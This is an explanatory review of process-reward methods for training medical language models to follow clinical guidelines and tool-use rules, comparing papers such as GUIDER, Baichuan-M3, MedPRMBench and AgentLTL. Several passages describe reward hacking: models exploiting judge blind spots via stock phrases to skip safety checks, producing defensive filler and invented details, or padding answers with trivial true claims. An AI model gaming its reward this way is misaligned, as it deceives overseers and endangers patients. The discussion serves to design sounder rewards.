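The process scores improved more than accuracy did. In the larger model, training raised Acquire from 30.2% to 53.9%, Appraise from 26.1% to 48.5%, Apply from 23.3% to 41.4% and Assess from 9.0% to 19.1%. Ask was already at 87% before training. Zhang and colleagues did not publish these scores for the model trained with only an outcome reward, so we can't attribute the rise entirely to the process reward.

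They retrained the smaller model with one criterion missing at a time. Each time, the score for the missing criterion fell, by 3 points for Ask and by 8 to 9 points for the others. Some scores for later stages fell too. Without Ask, for example, Appraise and Assess each dropped by more than 4 points. This is good evidence that the model learns the specific behaviour the judge scores.

This result is weaker evidence that the reasoning became sounder, because the judge that supplied the reward also produced the final scores. A second judge, Gemini 3 Flash, gave similar average scores and agreed on about 80% of the individual verdicts. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.52, or moderate agreement. Both judges are Google models and could share the same mistakes, and Zhang and colleagues did not measure either judge's agreement with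 clinicians.

Some criteria also reward a particular way of writing. One of the Assess questions requires the model to name a tempting idea, cite evidence against it and switch to a better one, so a model that starts with the right idea can pass only by writing down a wrong one first.

### Separate checks for guidelines and facts

A response can cover everything a guideline requires and still contain false statements. In *Baichuan-M3*, Dou, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe training a medical model from the Chinese company Baichuan with one scorer for coverage and another for false statements.

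The guideline scorer is a judge model with a list of clauses for each case, weighted from −10 for serious faults to +10 for important merits. It decides which clauses the response meets, and a formula converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. The fact scorer splits the response into single claims, searches medical sources for each and labels it supported, refuted or uncertain. The fact score runs from 0 down to −1 and is roughly the share of claims without support, with more weight on central claims. The full reward is

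R = guideline score + λ × fact score

where λ depends on the guideline score. It is close to 0 when that score is below 0.75, reaches 0.5 at 0.85 and is close to 1 above 0.95. Suppose a tenth of a response's claims lack support. With a guideline score of 0.70 it earns about 0.70, and with a guideline score of 0.95 it earns about 0.85. Early in training, false claims therefore cost almost nothing. Dou and colleagues chose this design because a constant penalty made the model too cautious and sharply lowered its medical performance.

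On HealthBench, a set of health conversations with grading criteria written by doctors, the model earned 66.2 points without the fact score, and sources refuted 4.68% of its claims. With the fact score, it earned 65.1 points, and sources refuted 2.45%. A developer who looked only at the HealthBench score would have chosen the model with nearly twice the rate of refuted claims.

These figures come from the developer, which measured false claims with a stricter version of its own fact scorer. The claim extractor in the training version found only 73% of the claims that GPT-5 found, so false statements among the rest went unpenalized. To save time, the training version also reused earlier verdicts for claims with similar embeddings. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that this could treat claims with slightly different dosages as equivalent, which is much the same problem as the missing "no".

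Baichuan-M3's training also deals with bad steps in good consultations. A scorer checks each exchange with the patient for faults such as repeated questions, and every fault has a factor between 0 and 1. The advantage of an exchange is

advantage = (factor × reward for the consultation − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

where the mean and standard deviation come from rewards without these penalties. Suppose a consultation earns 0.8 in a group with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1. An ordinary exchange gets +2. A repeated question, with a factor of 0.1, gets (0.08 − 0.6) ÷ 0.1 = −5.2, so training discourages it while reinforcing the rest of the consultation. FaithMed's small process term can't do this when the group contains both right and wrong answers. But the method needs an exchange to penalise, and a question that the agent never asked has no words of its own.

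### Verifiers that look up evidence

A judge model can make its own factual mistakes, which is a reason to give it reference material. Med-PRM (Yun and colleagues, 2025) is a process reward model that scores each step of a medical solution with guidelines and other retrieved documents in its prompt. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* that Med-PRM retrieves these documents only once, before it begins to judge, and returns a number without an explanation.

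Their own verifier, Med-TIV, reads a solution, searches for evidence about a doubtful claim, reads the results, and repeats this as often as needed before judging whether the solution contains an error. Reinforcement learning on Med-PRM's data rewarded it for reaching the correct verdict in the required format. The training used only labels for whole solutions, so Med-TIV, unlike Med-PRM, does not give each step a score that a developer could use as a process reward, though it does explain its verdict.

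Zhang, Wang and colleagues used Med-TIV to choose among up to 32 answers that another model, Qwen2.5-7B, had written to each question. On MedQA, the medical exam benchmark, a single answer was right 61.0% of the time and a majority vote 66.4%. Accuracy was 70.0% when Med-PRM chose the answer and 75.3% when Med-TIV did. Searching for evidence explains little of this improvement. In a separate comparison, a verifier that could not search raised accuracy by 8.6 points, and adding search raised it by another 0.9.

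The experiment measured whether the chosen answer was right, so a verifier that had only learned to recognise correct answers would also do well. It doesn't show how often Med-TIV finds a faulty step behind a correct answer. Qwen2.5-7B was also not trained on Med-TIV's verdicts, so the results don't show what a model would learn from them.

### Errors that the scorers miss

Testing a scorer directly requires solutions with the bad steps already marked. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba built a set of these in *MedPRMBench*. They took questions from seven medical datasets and paired each question's correct chain of reasoning with a corrupted copy. Language models inserted 14 types of error, such as a changed dose, an invented finding, a reversed order of events or a deleted safety check. A program then compared the two texts to confirm which steps had changed.

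Eighty-six physicians reviewed the results, leaving 6,500 test questions with 113,910 labelled steps and another 6,870 questions for training. One corrupted chain of reasoning cites the result of a blood test the patient never had, relies on it in later steps and still reaches the correct diagnosis.

The task is to label every step as correct or wrong. The main score is the average of two F1 values, one for finding wrong steps and one for recognising correct ones.

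| Scorer | Score | Wrong steps found |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained on the benchmark's training questions | 86.6% | – |
| GPT-5.4, the best of 20 models working from a prompt alone | 75.4% | – |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 57.9% | 39.9% |
| TxGemma-9B | 57.7% | 45.5% |
| Meditron3-8B | 46.8% | 9.7% |

Meditron3-8B, which often misread the tuning-fork tests in Lavrenko and Molodnitskaia's study, is at the low end. It found fewer than one in ten of the wrong steps, but scored 46.8% because half of the score depends on recognising correct steps. Scorers with similar overall scores can also differ widely in how well they find errors. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B and TxGemma-9B have almost the same overall score, but TxGemma identified the first wrong step in 47% of cases and HuatuoGPT in 26%.

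The trained Qwen3-8B scorer was much better, but it still missed nearly half of the missing prerequisites and about a third of the missing safety checks. These were the error types it detected least well, and Zheng and colleagues had created both by deleting a step. As with the mathematics labels, a deleted step leaves no line to mark, so the scorer must detect that a later step lacks support. Including these two error types in the training data raised the share found by 7.4 percentage points for prerequisites and 20.2 for safety checks. Reward models trained on mathematics missed most of the clinical errors.

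The trained scorer may do worse on naturally occurring mistakes, because the errors it was trained and tested on came from the same process. The labels are also uncertain. When a second physician independently reviewed 1,000 of the corrupted chains, the two agreed on 84.7% of steps, with a kappa of 0.69. That is better than the agreement between FaithMed's two judges, but even doctors often disagree about which steps are wrong.

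### How a blind spot shapes the model

A scorer that fails to detect a third of omitted safety checks could still be useful for training if its errors were random. Solutions that omit the check would earn less on average than solutions that include it, so over many rollouts training would favour the check.

A judge's misses do more damage if they follow a pattern. Suppose a judge catches every missing allergy check unless the solution contains the words "after routine safety checks", and a third of the solutions without a check contain them. At first the judge catches two-thirds of the omissions. But solutions with the phrase get full marks without the check, so training makes them more common. Eventually nearly every solution that omits the check contains the phrase, and the judge catches almost none of them. The judge's benchmark score would not reveal this decline, because the benchmark's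 text doesn't come from a model trained against that judge.

Dou and colleagues saw similar patterns while training their models. When the guideline clauses depended only on the question, the earlier model, Baichuan-M2, learned to write long answers with defensive stock phrases and invented details. In simulated consultations, a reward for the whole conversation raised the guideline score but led the model to repeat questions. A repetition penalty, also applied to the whole conversation, reduced the repeats but made the questioning much less logical. Scoring each exchange separately worked better on both counts.

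If a model is penalized for the share of its claims that are false, it can lower the penalty by adding true but trivial statements. Baichuan-M3's fact scorer counters this by grouping claims that mean the same thing and giving less weight to marginal ones.

The company also updates the guideline clauses during training. A program looks for responses that score well despite hidden faults and drafts new clauses to penalise those faults. Human experts then review the drafts. Once the model stops breaking an added clause, the system retires it to keep the reward focused on current problems. Retiring a clause that enforces a mandatory check would be unsafe, because the model may start to skip the check when the reward no longer depends on it.

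## Rewarding the decision paths in clinical guidelines

In many clinical guidelines, the doctor follows one branch if a finding is present and another if it is absent, until they reach a recommendation. A decision flow is the sequence of conditions and actions leading from a patient's case to a decision. Bhatt and Zitnik (2026), in *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning*, used these flows as a process reward in a method called GUIDER. Their model answered more questions correctly than a model trained on answers alone, and a judge model rated its flows much closer to the guideline. But the reward compares words and favours one annotated flow per case, and the experiments don't separate its effect from that of the supervised training done alongside it.

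### Several valid flows for one answer

Suppose a patient arrives at hospital with chest pain. One doctor suspects a heart attack from the symptoms, finds the first heart tracing inconclusive, and orders a troponin test. Another estimates from age and medical history that the patient's risk is in the middle range, and orders the same test. Both paths are reasonable, but a reward that compares every path with a single annotated one would penalize one of the two doctors. Bhatt and Zitnik call this existence of several valid paths to the same decision path multiplicity. Their example compares a guideline from NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England, with one from the Brazilian Society of Cardiology. The two reach the same advice on troponin testing through different steps.

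A valid flow can also end before it settles the answer. Both doctors' flows end with "measure troponin". If the question is whether the patient can go home, the answer depends on the test result, so a model could follow either flow exactly and still get it wrong. Bhatt and Zitnik call this the path–answer gap, and it is why they score the flow and the answer separately.

How much freedom a model should have depends on the rule it works under. Two guidelines may permit different routes to a decision, but a hospital that has adopted one may require its staff to follow it.

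### From an annotated flow to a reward

During training, GUIDER uses one language model in two roles, with a different prompt for each. The controller proposes flows that a guideline might support. The policy writes its own flow and then an answer, without seeing the proposals. Each training case includes one annotated reference flow. Computing the reward takes six steps.

1. **Sample candidates.** The controller writes several flows for the case. The main experiment used four, with at most four steps each.
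2. **Score coverage.** Each candidate m gets a score for the share of reference steps that it matches:

   sₘ = c × (reference steps matched ÷ all reference steps)

   Here c is a scaling constant. Bhatt and Zitnik don't report its value, so the examples below assume 1.
3. **Weight the candidates.** Candidates with better coverage get more weight, and the weights add up to 1:

   wₘ = exp(sₘ ÷ 0.2) ÷ Σⱼ exp(sⱼ ÷ 0.2)
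4. **Compare words.** The program drops common words and any word of one or two characters. The similarity J between the policy's flow and a candidate is the number of distinct words they share, divided by the number of distinct words in either.
5. **Combine.** The process score is

   R_proc = Σₘ wₘ × sₘ × J(policy's flow, candidate m)
6. **Apply the gate.** The full reward is

   R = R_ans + λ × R_ans × R_proc

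   where R_ans is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and λ is 0.2.

For example, "suspected heart attack, measure troponin" and "suspected heart attack, repeat tracing" share three of their seven distinct words, so J is 0.43. Adding irrelevant words lowers J, so the policy can't improve its score simply by writing more.

GRPO trains the policy on R. The same update trains the controller to imitate the reference flow, as in SFT. The policy and controller share a network, so this imitation also changes the policy. After training, the developer discards the controller prompt, and the policy works from the patient's case without access to any guideline.

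### What the gate does to the training signal

If a rollout gets a process score of 0.5 for following the guideline and 0 otherwise, following it adds 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 to the reward for a correct answer.

If all four rollouts in a group are correct and two of them follow the guideline, the rewards are 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.1. The mean is 1.05 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1, and training pushes the model away from correct answers that ignore the guideline. If one of the rollouts that ignored the guideline is also wrong, the rewards are 0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.1, and the advantages are about −1.73, 0.43, 0.65 and 0.65. The correct rollout that ignored the guideline then has a positive advantage, about two-thirds as large as that of the rollouts that followed it.

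Process credit therefore matters most once the model already answers well, when the outcome reward alone no longer provides a training signal. If all the answers in a group earn the same outcome reward, the size of λ hardly matters, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. Two answers with process scores of 0.50 and 0.49 would receive advantages of +1 and −1, so an accidental difference in wording can affect training as strongly as a missing step.

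A developer could combine the two scores in other ways. An ungated sum, R_ans + λ × R_proc, gives process credit even when the answer is wrong. A strict gate reverses GUIDER's gate and gives credit for the answer only if the rollout followed the procedure. The table shows how each design scores one rollout of each kind.

| Rollout | GUIDER's gate: reward | Advantage | Ungated sum: reward | Advantage | Strict gate: reward | Advantage |
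|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, followed | 1.1 | +1.09 | 1.1 | +1.09 | 1 | +1.73 |
| Right, skipped | 1.0 | +0.90 | 1.0 | +0.90 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Wrong, followed | 0 | −1.00 | 0.1 | −0.90 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Wrong, skipped | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −1.09 | 0 | −0.58 |

When every answer in the group is wrong, the ungated sum still distinguishes good flows from bad ones, whereas GUIDER's gate gives no signal. But the ungated sum can also reward a model for guideline-like text on questions it can't answer.

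Only the strict gate discourages the shortcut in this mixed group, so it suits a mandatory check best. But a model that rarely follows the procedure would rarely receive a reward, leaving it little to learn from. Scoring mistakes also do more harm under the strict gate. If the scorer rejects a valid flow, the model loses its entire reward, compared with a bonus of 0.1 under GUIDER. That risk may be acceptable when a program searches a log for a required call, but it is much harder to accept when the scorer compares words.

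### Accuracy and adherence on MedGUIDE

Bhatt and Zitnik trained and tested mainly on a benchmark of cancer questions from *MedGUIDE* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025). Li and colleagues built the benchmark from 55 decision trees for 17 cancers in the guidelines of the US National Comprehensive Cancer Network. For each path through a tree, language models wrote a matching patient case. The answer options are the tree's end points, and the correct answer is the one that the case's path leads to. Li and colleagues kept 7,747 of 16,000 questions after filtering for quality.

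In one question, a 72-year-old woman's lung cancer has progressed after two rounds of treatment, and she is too ill to do much for herself. The correct option is to give palliative care and consider a single chemotherapy drug or radiotherapy. The GUIDER model included the relapse and her poor condition in its flow, then chose that option.

Weighted accuracy gives a question with c options a weight proportional to 1 − 1/c, because guessing is harder with more options. A question with five options has a weight of 0.8, and one with two has a weight of 0.5. GPT-5.4 judged adherence by comparing the model's flow with the annotated one. Bhatt and Zitnik describe a scale from 0 to 5 but report values such as 73.5. If they multiplied the scores by 20, 73.5 corresponds to about 3.7. A score of 3 means the flow misses an important criterion, branch or action, and a 4 means it has only minor omissions.

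The table compares training methods for Qwen3-14B, a general model with 14 billion parameters. "Flows" means that training also used the annotated flow, as text to imitate in SFT and as a process reward in GRPO.

| Training | Weighted accuracy | Adherence | AMEGA-LLM (0–50) | RealMedQA (0–5) | CancerGUIDE (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUIDER | 82.5 | 73.5 | 22.3 | 1.90 | 2.40 |
| None | 52.3 | 47.2 | 17.2 | 1.62 | 1.71 |
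| SFT on answers | 78.0 | 53.1 | 20.3 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| SFT, then GRPO, on answers | 80.1 | 54.5 | 20.5 | 1.81 | 1.75 |
| SFT on answers and flows | 64.0 | 71.3 | 18.8 | 1.82 | 1.80 |
| SFT, then GRPO, on answers and flows | 68.2 | 71.6 | 19.1 | 1.85 | 1.82 |

(The last three columns come from benchmarks that played no part in training. AMEGA-LLM has open-ended clinical cases, RealMedQA has questions that NICE recommendations answer, and CancerGUIDE asks for lung cancer treatments.)

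Training on answers raised accuracy by more than 25 points but had little effect on adherence. Compared with imitating answers alone, imitating both answers and flows raised adherence by 18 points and lowered accuracy by 14. GUIDER's adherence is only 1.9 points higher than that of the best model trained by SFT on flows, so its main achievement is reaching that level without losing accuracy.

It is unclear which part of GUIDER achieved this. GUIDER started from the model that had imitated answers only, whereas the runs with flows started from one that had imitated both answers and flows. GUIDER then learned the annotated flows through both the controller's imitation and the reward. Bhatt and Zitnik do not report a run with the imitation but a plain outcome reward, which would have isolated the reward's contribution, or a run with an ungated reward, which would have tested the gate.

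Bhatt and Zitnik attribute the loss of accuracy under SFT on flows to the path–answer gap. That explanation doesn't fit MedGUIDE well, because a flow that follows the right path to its end point has reached the correct option. (They also trained on some other guideline questions, where the gap may be wider.) The model may instead have taken a wrong branch early and followed it to a wrong answer. SFT may also have taught the answer less effectively, because it trains on every token and the answer is a single letter after a much longer flow.

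### Rewards for format and for early mistakes

Bhatt and Zitnik also compared GUIDER with three other process rewards. FaithMed uses step-by-step evidence criteria, while CRPO and MRPO combine process and answer credit in quite different ways.

Gu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical-R1*, introduced CRPO, an ungated sum:

R = 10 × accuracy + reasoning score + 0.5 × consistency

The reasoning score is 1 if the response puts its analysis and conclusion in the required sections, and 1.5 if the conclusion also refers back to the analysis. The consistency score penalizes irrelevant text, such as words in another language. A wrong answer in perfect form earns 2 of the 12 available points, and no part of the reward depends on a guideline.

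In their own tests with a 3-billion-parameter model, Gu and colleagues raised accuracy on an Indian medical exam benchmark from 46.8% to 55.1%. GRPO with a reward for accuracy and basic format reached 49.9%. The number of links that judge models counted between patient findings and medical conclusions rose from 1.4 to 5.4 per response, but unsupported claims also rose, from 0.40 to 0.64. Longer reasoning could raise both counts.

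MRPO, which Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Breaking Failure Cascades*, is for questions about medical images. Before designing it, Jung and colleagues had examined the reasoning of four models sentence by sentence. They found that the earlier the first invalid step came, the more likely the answer was to be wrong, and the more of the later steps failed too. MRPO therefore penalizes early mistakes most. A judge model marks each of the K steps as valid or invalid, and if the final answer is wrong, step k gets

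- valid: +|A|
- invalid: −exp(1 − (k − 1) ÷ (K − 1)) × |A|

where A is the rollout's ordinary GRPO advantage. With five steps and |A| = 1, an invalid first step gets −2.72, an invalid third step −1.65 and an invalid last step −1. This reverses GUIDER's priorities, since MRPO adjusts the credit for individual steps only when the answer is wrong. If the answer is right, every step gets the same advantage, although the share of valid steps still forms part of the rollout's reward.

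A step counts as valid if it agrees with the reference reasoning or helps to reach the answer. MRPO therefore penalizes unusual routes less than a comparison with the reference alone would. But the model can skip a check without penalty, because a missing step has no tokens to penalize. Jung and colleagues report that early failures fell from 58.6% to 13.4%, as judged by the same criteria used for the reward.

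| Method | Weighted accuracy | Adherence | AMEGA-LLM | RealMedQA | CancerGUIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRPO | 75.3 | 70.4 | 21.2 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| FaithMed | 77.8 | 66.9 | 20.7 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| MRPO | 79.2 | 67.5 | 21.9 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| GUIDER | 82.5 | 73.5 | 22.3 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, for reference | 70.0 | 67.2 | 19.1 | 2.8 | 2.6 |

The first four rows are averages over three training runs of Qwen3-14B. GUIDER's lead on MedGUIDE is several times the variation between runs, and it also led when the starting model was Gemma4-12B. On RealMedQA and CancerGUIDE, its lead over MRPO is 0.1, about the same as the standard deviation. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, did better than GUIDER on both but worse on MedGUIDE, where GUIDER had the advantage of training on similar questions. The whole MedGUIDE benchmark is built from only 55 trees, so many test cases probably share a tree with training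 cases.

CRPO scored 70.4 for adherence, although its reward has no guideline content. That is close to GUIDER's 73.5 and far above the 54.5 of GRPO with a reward for answers alone. The reason is unclear. The judge may give higher scores to well-organised reasoning, or a required structure may help the model state the relevant conditions. Either way, much of GUIDER's gain in adherence over answer-only training may not require a reward based on guidelines. The comparison is also weaker because Bhatt and Zitnik don't explain how they adapted a method for images and a method for searching medical literature to these text questions.

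### How much room there is for another valid flow

GUIDER samples several flows to credit more than one valid route, but it weights them by how closely each one matches a single reference. The following invented candidates show this.

| Candidate | Reference steps covered | Weight | Most credit it can give |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 4 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| B | 3 of 4 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| C | 2 of 4 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
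| D | 1 of 4 | 0.02 | 0.004 |

Suppose D is a valid route that the annotated flow doesn't take. A policy that writes D word for word receives 0.004 for matching it, plus a little for any words D shares with the other candidates. A policy that writes A receives at least 0.72. A smaller scaling constant would make the weights more equal, but D's credit would still be low because coverage also enters the formula directly. A valid flow that matches no reference step gives no credit.

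Sampling four candidate flows instead of one raised weighted accuracy from 77.1 to 82.5 and adherence from 70.2 to 73.5. Bhatt and Zitnik take this as evidence that several flows capture path multiplicity. The improvement could also arise because the best of four attempts usually comes closer to the reference than a single attempt, which would make the reward less noisy. Comparing the policy directly with the reference, while leaving the rest of GUIDER unchanged, would help distinguish these explanations.

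MedGUIDE can hardly test for path multiplicity, because each end point of a tree has only one path leading to it and the adherence judge compares the flow with that path. The judge accepts different wording, but it would mark down a route from another guideline even if doctors considered it sound. The judge is also given the correct option and the model's answer, so a correct answer could raise the adherence score even though the judge is instructed not to grade mainly on the answer.

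Word overlap creates other problems. "Possible heart attack" and "suspected acute coronary syndrome" have no words in common, although a doctor might use either for the same patient. The program discards words of one or two characters, so "prior chemotherapy" and "no prior chemotherapy" become identical. It also discards most small numbers. Cancer doctors use the ECOG scale to describe how well a patient can function, and the difference between "ECOG PS 1" (able to do light work) and "ECOG PS 3" (capable of only limited self-care) can change the treatment on MedGUIDE, but the program reduces both to "ecog".

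The order of the steps doesn't affect the reward either, since J compares sets of words and coverage counts matched steps. A flow that puts a treatment before the check for a contraindication gets the same reward as one with the same words in the right order. Bhatt and Zitnik acknowledge that word overlap can miss clinical equivalence and suggest semantic matching or a comparison that clinicians have validated.

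### Running the guideline as a program

Because a guideline's logic is explicit, a computer can execute it. *MedGuideX* (Shen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used language models to turn recommendations from 841 US guidelines into 2,793 short Python functions. Each function takes a patient's details, tests the conditions in order and returns the recommendation. Shen and colleagues ran the functions on invented patients, and a language model described the conditions on each executed path. This produced 4,963 questions, each with an answer and an explanation that follow the guideline's logic, provided the function represents that logic correctly.

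They also created about 5,000 counterfactual questions. Under an invented rule, for example, a patient with a blood pressure reading of 140 to 159 gets treatment only if they have diabetes, and one with a reading of 130 to 139 gets a review only if they have diabetes. The model is told that a patient with a reading of 150 qualified for treatment, but not whether the patient has diabetes. To work out what would happen if the reading were 135, the model has to infer that the patient has diabetes, change the reading, and conclude that the patient needs a review.

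Shen and colleagues first trained the final MedGuideX model to imitate the explanations for both kinds of question. They then applied GRPO to the ordinary questions, rewarding only correct answers in the right format. The executed path therefore shapes the model through imitation, while reinforcement learning rewards a correct answer however the model reached it. GUIDER still rewards the flow during reinforcement learning.

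MedGuideX raised a 9-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on four diagnosis and exam benchmarks from 53.3% to 58.8%. In another run, Shen and colleagues started from the same imitation stage and used the same questions, but added a judge's score for how well the reasoning agreed with a retrieved recommendation. With this ungated sum as the reward, accuracy reached only 56.2%. They attribute MedGuideX's lead to the precision of executable functions, but both runs had learned from the functions' answers and explanations, so the added judge score is the likelier cause. It may have been inaccurate, or it may have shifted training away from getting the answer right. They don't report whether it made the reasoning follow guidelines more closely.

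Shen and colleagues also tried training on the counterfactual questions with a strict reward, which the model earned only if it inferred the hidden fact correctly, that fact reproduced the original recommendation, and the final answer was right. They left this stage out of the final model because GRPO on ordinary questions worked better. The two versions used different questions as well as different rewards, so the result doesn't show that the strict reward caused the difference.

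Two physicians compared the reasoning of MedGuideX and GPT-5 on 30 cases that both models had diagnosed correctly. They preferred MedGuideX's reasoning for completeness in 36 of 40 judgements and GPT-5's in 3. Their judgements on clarity were almost evenly split. The comparison is useful evidence of reasoning quality when the answers are equally good, but it doesn't establish that the executed paths produced that quality, because the physicians didn't see the model as it was before training. They also didn't check whether the reasoning followed a particular guideline.

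### Measuring adherence to a supplied guideline

GUIDER and MedGuideX both store the guideline in the model's parameters, so a developer must retrain them when the guideline changes. *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can follow a guideline provided as input. Its benchmark, MEGA-CDP, contains 42,353 cases from 2,274 English and Chinese guidelines. GPT-5.2 converted each guideline into a tree and wrote a case for each path. In the simpler of two tests, the model reads the guideline and the full case, then writes its steps and a decision.

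The scoring takes the order of steps into account, unlike GUIDER's word comparison. GPT-5.4 Mini rates how well each step the model wrote matches each reference step, and the program converts the ratings to values between 0 and 1. The distance between two steps is 1 minus that value. Dynamic time warping then pairs the steps in the two sequences to make the total distance as small as possible, without changing the order of either sequence. The pathway cost is the average distance over the pairs.

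Suppose the reference path is to assess symptoms, record a heart tracing and then measure troponin. If a model leaves out the tracing but does the rest perfectly, the three pairs have distances of 0, 1 and 0, so the penalty is 33%. If it includes all three steps but swaps the last two, the penalty is at least 50%, whereas GUIDER's similarity measure would give it a perfect score of 1.

Chen and colleagues tested 16 models on 7,458 cases. Five of them show how little accuracy can reveal about the steps.

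| Model | Accuracy | Pathway cost (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63.1% | 28.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.4% | 32.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 75.8% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-30B, standard version | 63.0% | 34.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, extended-reasoning version | 63.0% | 50.2% |

GPT-5.4 had the lowest pathway cost of all 16 models but made far fewer correct decisions than Qwen3-235B, the most accurate model. The two versions of Qwen3-30B were equally accurate, but the one that reasons at length before answering deviated much more from the reference.

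In the harder test, the model must get the facts by questioning a simulated patient, and its questions count as its steps. Average accuracy fell by 40.5 percentage points and pathway cost rose by 27. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best on both measures, with 45.4% accuracy and a pathway cost of 55.9%. Even when it reached the right decision, it could omit steps, reverse them or ask redundant questions.

Models can rank differently depending on the measure. Baichuan-M3, whose training included rewards for covering guideline clauses, had a higher pathway cost in this test than Qwen3-235B, the model it was built from (68.3% against 63.7%). Chen and colleagues conclude that medical training may have weakened its adherence. But they also calculated the share of reference steps that each model covered in the right order, which doesn't penalize extra questions. Baichuan-M3 scored highest of all 16 models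 on this measure, at 52.9%, compared with 36.7% for Qwen3-235B. The second measure may be more relevant for a mandatory procedure, where omitting a check is usually worse than asking an unnecessary question.

Chen and colleagues also compared ways of matching steps. Pathway costs based on GPT-5.4 Mini and on a small Qwen model correlated at 0.79. BERTScore, which compares texts by the similarity of their word embeddings, correlated at only 0.48 with GPT-5.4 Mini. GUIDER's word overlap is cruder than BERTScore because it counts only identical words, so it may agree even less with a judge that assesses meaning.

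Two human annotators picked which pathway in each of 200 model-written pairs was closer to the reference. Pathway cost matched their choices 90% of the time, as often as they agreed with each other. But the benchmark, like MedGUIDE, has only one reference path per case, so a model that took a different but clinically valid route would still get a high cost.

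## Rewarding compliance with rules about tools and their order

When an agent works through tools, a program can check its steps in the execution trace, without the word comparison used by GUIDER or the judge model's ratings used for the pathway cost in MEGA-CDP. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) wrote procedures as formal rules about these traces, then used the same rules to score agents, block their calls and train a model. On procedures absent from training, the trained model gained 38 points in accuracy and 17.5 points in compliance. However, the study did not train a model on answers alone for comparison, and its rules also penalise some harmless changes in the order of steps.

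### Two rules in temporal logic

Consider an agent that recommends drugs. One rule might be that it must check for contraindications (reasons why a drug could harm this patient) before it recommends anything. Another might be that it must follow every literature search with a citation. Temporal logic is a notation for such statements about the order of events:

¬recommend W check

G(search → F cite)

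The symbol ¬ means "not", and W means "until, or for ever if that never happens". The first formula therefore forbids a recommendation until the agent has made the check. G means "at every point" and F means "now or later", so the second formula requires a citation at some point after each search.

| Calls, in order | Check before recommending | Citation after every search |
|---|---|---|
| check, search, cite, recommend | Kept | Kept |
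| search, cite, recommend, check | Broken | Kept |
| check, search, recommend | Kept | Broken |
| search, search, cite, check, recommend | Kept | Kept |
| (no calls) | Kept | Kept |

In the fourth row, one citation covers two searches, which whoever wrote the rule may not have intended. An agent that does nothing also satisfies both rules, so a procedure needs another rule that requires something to happen, such as F recommend.

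The first rule has the same scope problem as the second. If an agent handles two patients in one session, a check on the first patient permits a recommendation for both. AgentLTL can repeat a rule for every item in a list, so the author could require a separate check for each patient.

A rule about order also lets training penalise a specific call in the trace when a step is missing. Under the first rule, that call is the recommendation made too early. Scorers of written reasoning often have nothing to penalise when a step is missing.

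A program can detect a violation of the first rule as soon as the agent tries to make a recommendation without a check, and can block the recommendation. It has to wait until the run ends to judge the second rule, because the agent may still add a citation for an earlier search.

### Conformance checking

These rules come from process mining, a field that uses software event logs to study how organisations work. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025) describes conformance checking as comparing a log with a model of the intended process, reporting where they differ, and calculating how well each case conforms. *Compliance monitoring in business processes* distinguishes logs of completed cases from logs of cases under way, where a warning can still help.

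Hospitals can use the method by treating a guideline as the process model and care records as the log. *A process mining approach for clinical guidelines compliance* did this for rectal cancer, using guidelines from the European Society for Medical Oncology. The software represented the guideline as a set of patient states, with rules for moving between them. One rule checked whether the radiotherapy dose was between 45 and 54 gray.

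AgentLTL's notation builds on DECLARE, a 2007 language for describing business processes by their constraints. Both example rules are standard DECLARE patterns, which *Time to Reason* (2026) lists as "precedence" and "response". A precedence rule fixes the order of two events and leaves everything else free. That suits regulated work, where some steps are mandatory and the rest are up to the worker.

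### From broken rules to a score

Each rule in a procedure has a weight, and the compliance score is

C = 1 − (total weight of the broken rules ÷ total weight of all the rules)

Suppose the drug agent must follow three rules: read the patient's record before recommending (weight 3), check contraindications (weight 2), and cite searches (weight 1). An agent that skips only the contraindication check scores 1 − 2/6 = 0.67. The same trace always gets the same score, and the program can list which rules the agent broke.

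The weakness for regulated work is that an agent can make up for skipping a mandatory step by following other rules. An agent that makes the contraindication check without first reading the record scores 0.50, less than the agent that never checked. Adding rules also makes each one count for less. With four more easy rules of weight 1, the agent that skipped the check would score 0.80.

One remedy is to give a score of 0 to any response that breaks a hard constraint. *CARE* (2026), a method for training models on lists of criteria, does this and leaves all other scores unchanged. With the contraindication check as a hard constraint, the score of 0.67 becomes 0. The drawback, as with a strict gate on the answer, is that a model that rarely complies has little to learn from.

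A large penalty is not equivalent to enforcing a hard rule, because it can fail to deter a shortcut that rarely breaks the rule. Suppose a shortcut earns 1 point more than the proper method and breaks the rule once in 1,000 attempts. A penalty of 500 lowers the shortcut's average reward by only 0.5 points, so the shortcut still scores higher. The penalty would have to exceed 1,000 to change that, and *SARC* (2026) points out that such extreme values make the reward numerically difficult to train on. SARC therefore puts hard constraints in the software around the agent. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) gives similar advice for physical systems such as vehicles and power grids, recommending strict filters in operation and softer penalties during training.

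### Six layers of rules from one reference trace

Elkoussy and Perez tested AgentLTL on 12 artificial procedures with loops, branches and lists. The tools have uninformative names and do arithmetic, such as computing 3x + 1. In a typical task, the agent gets a list of numbers, sends the even ones to one tool and the odd ones to another, then passes the results to a third tool that adds them up.

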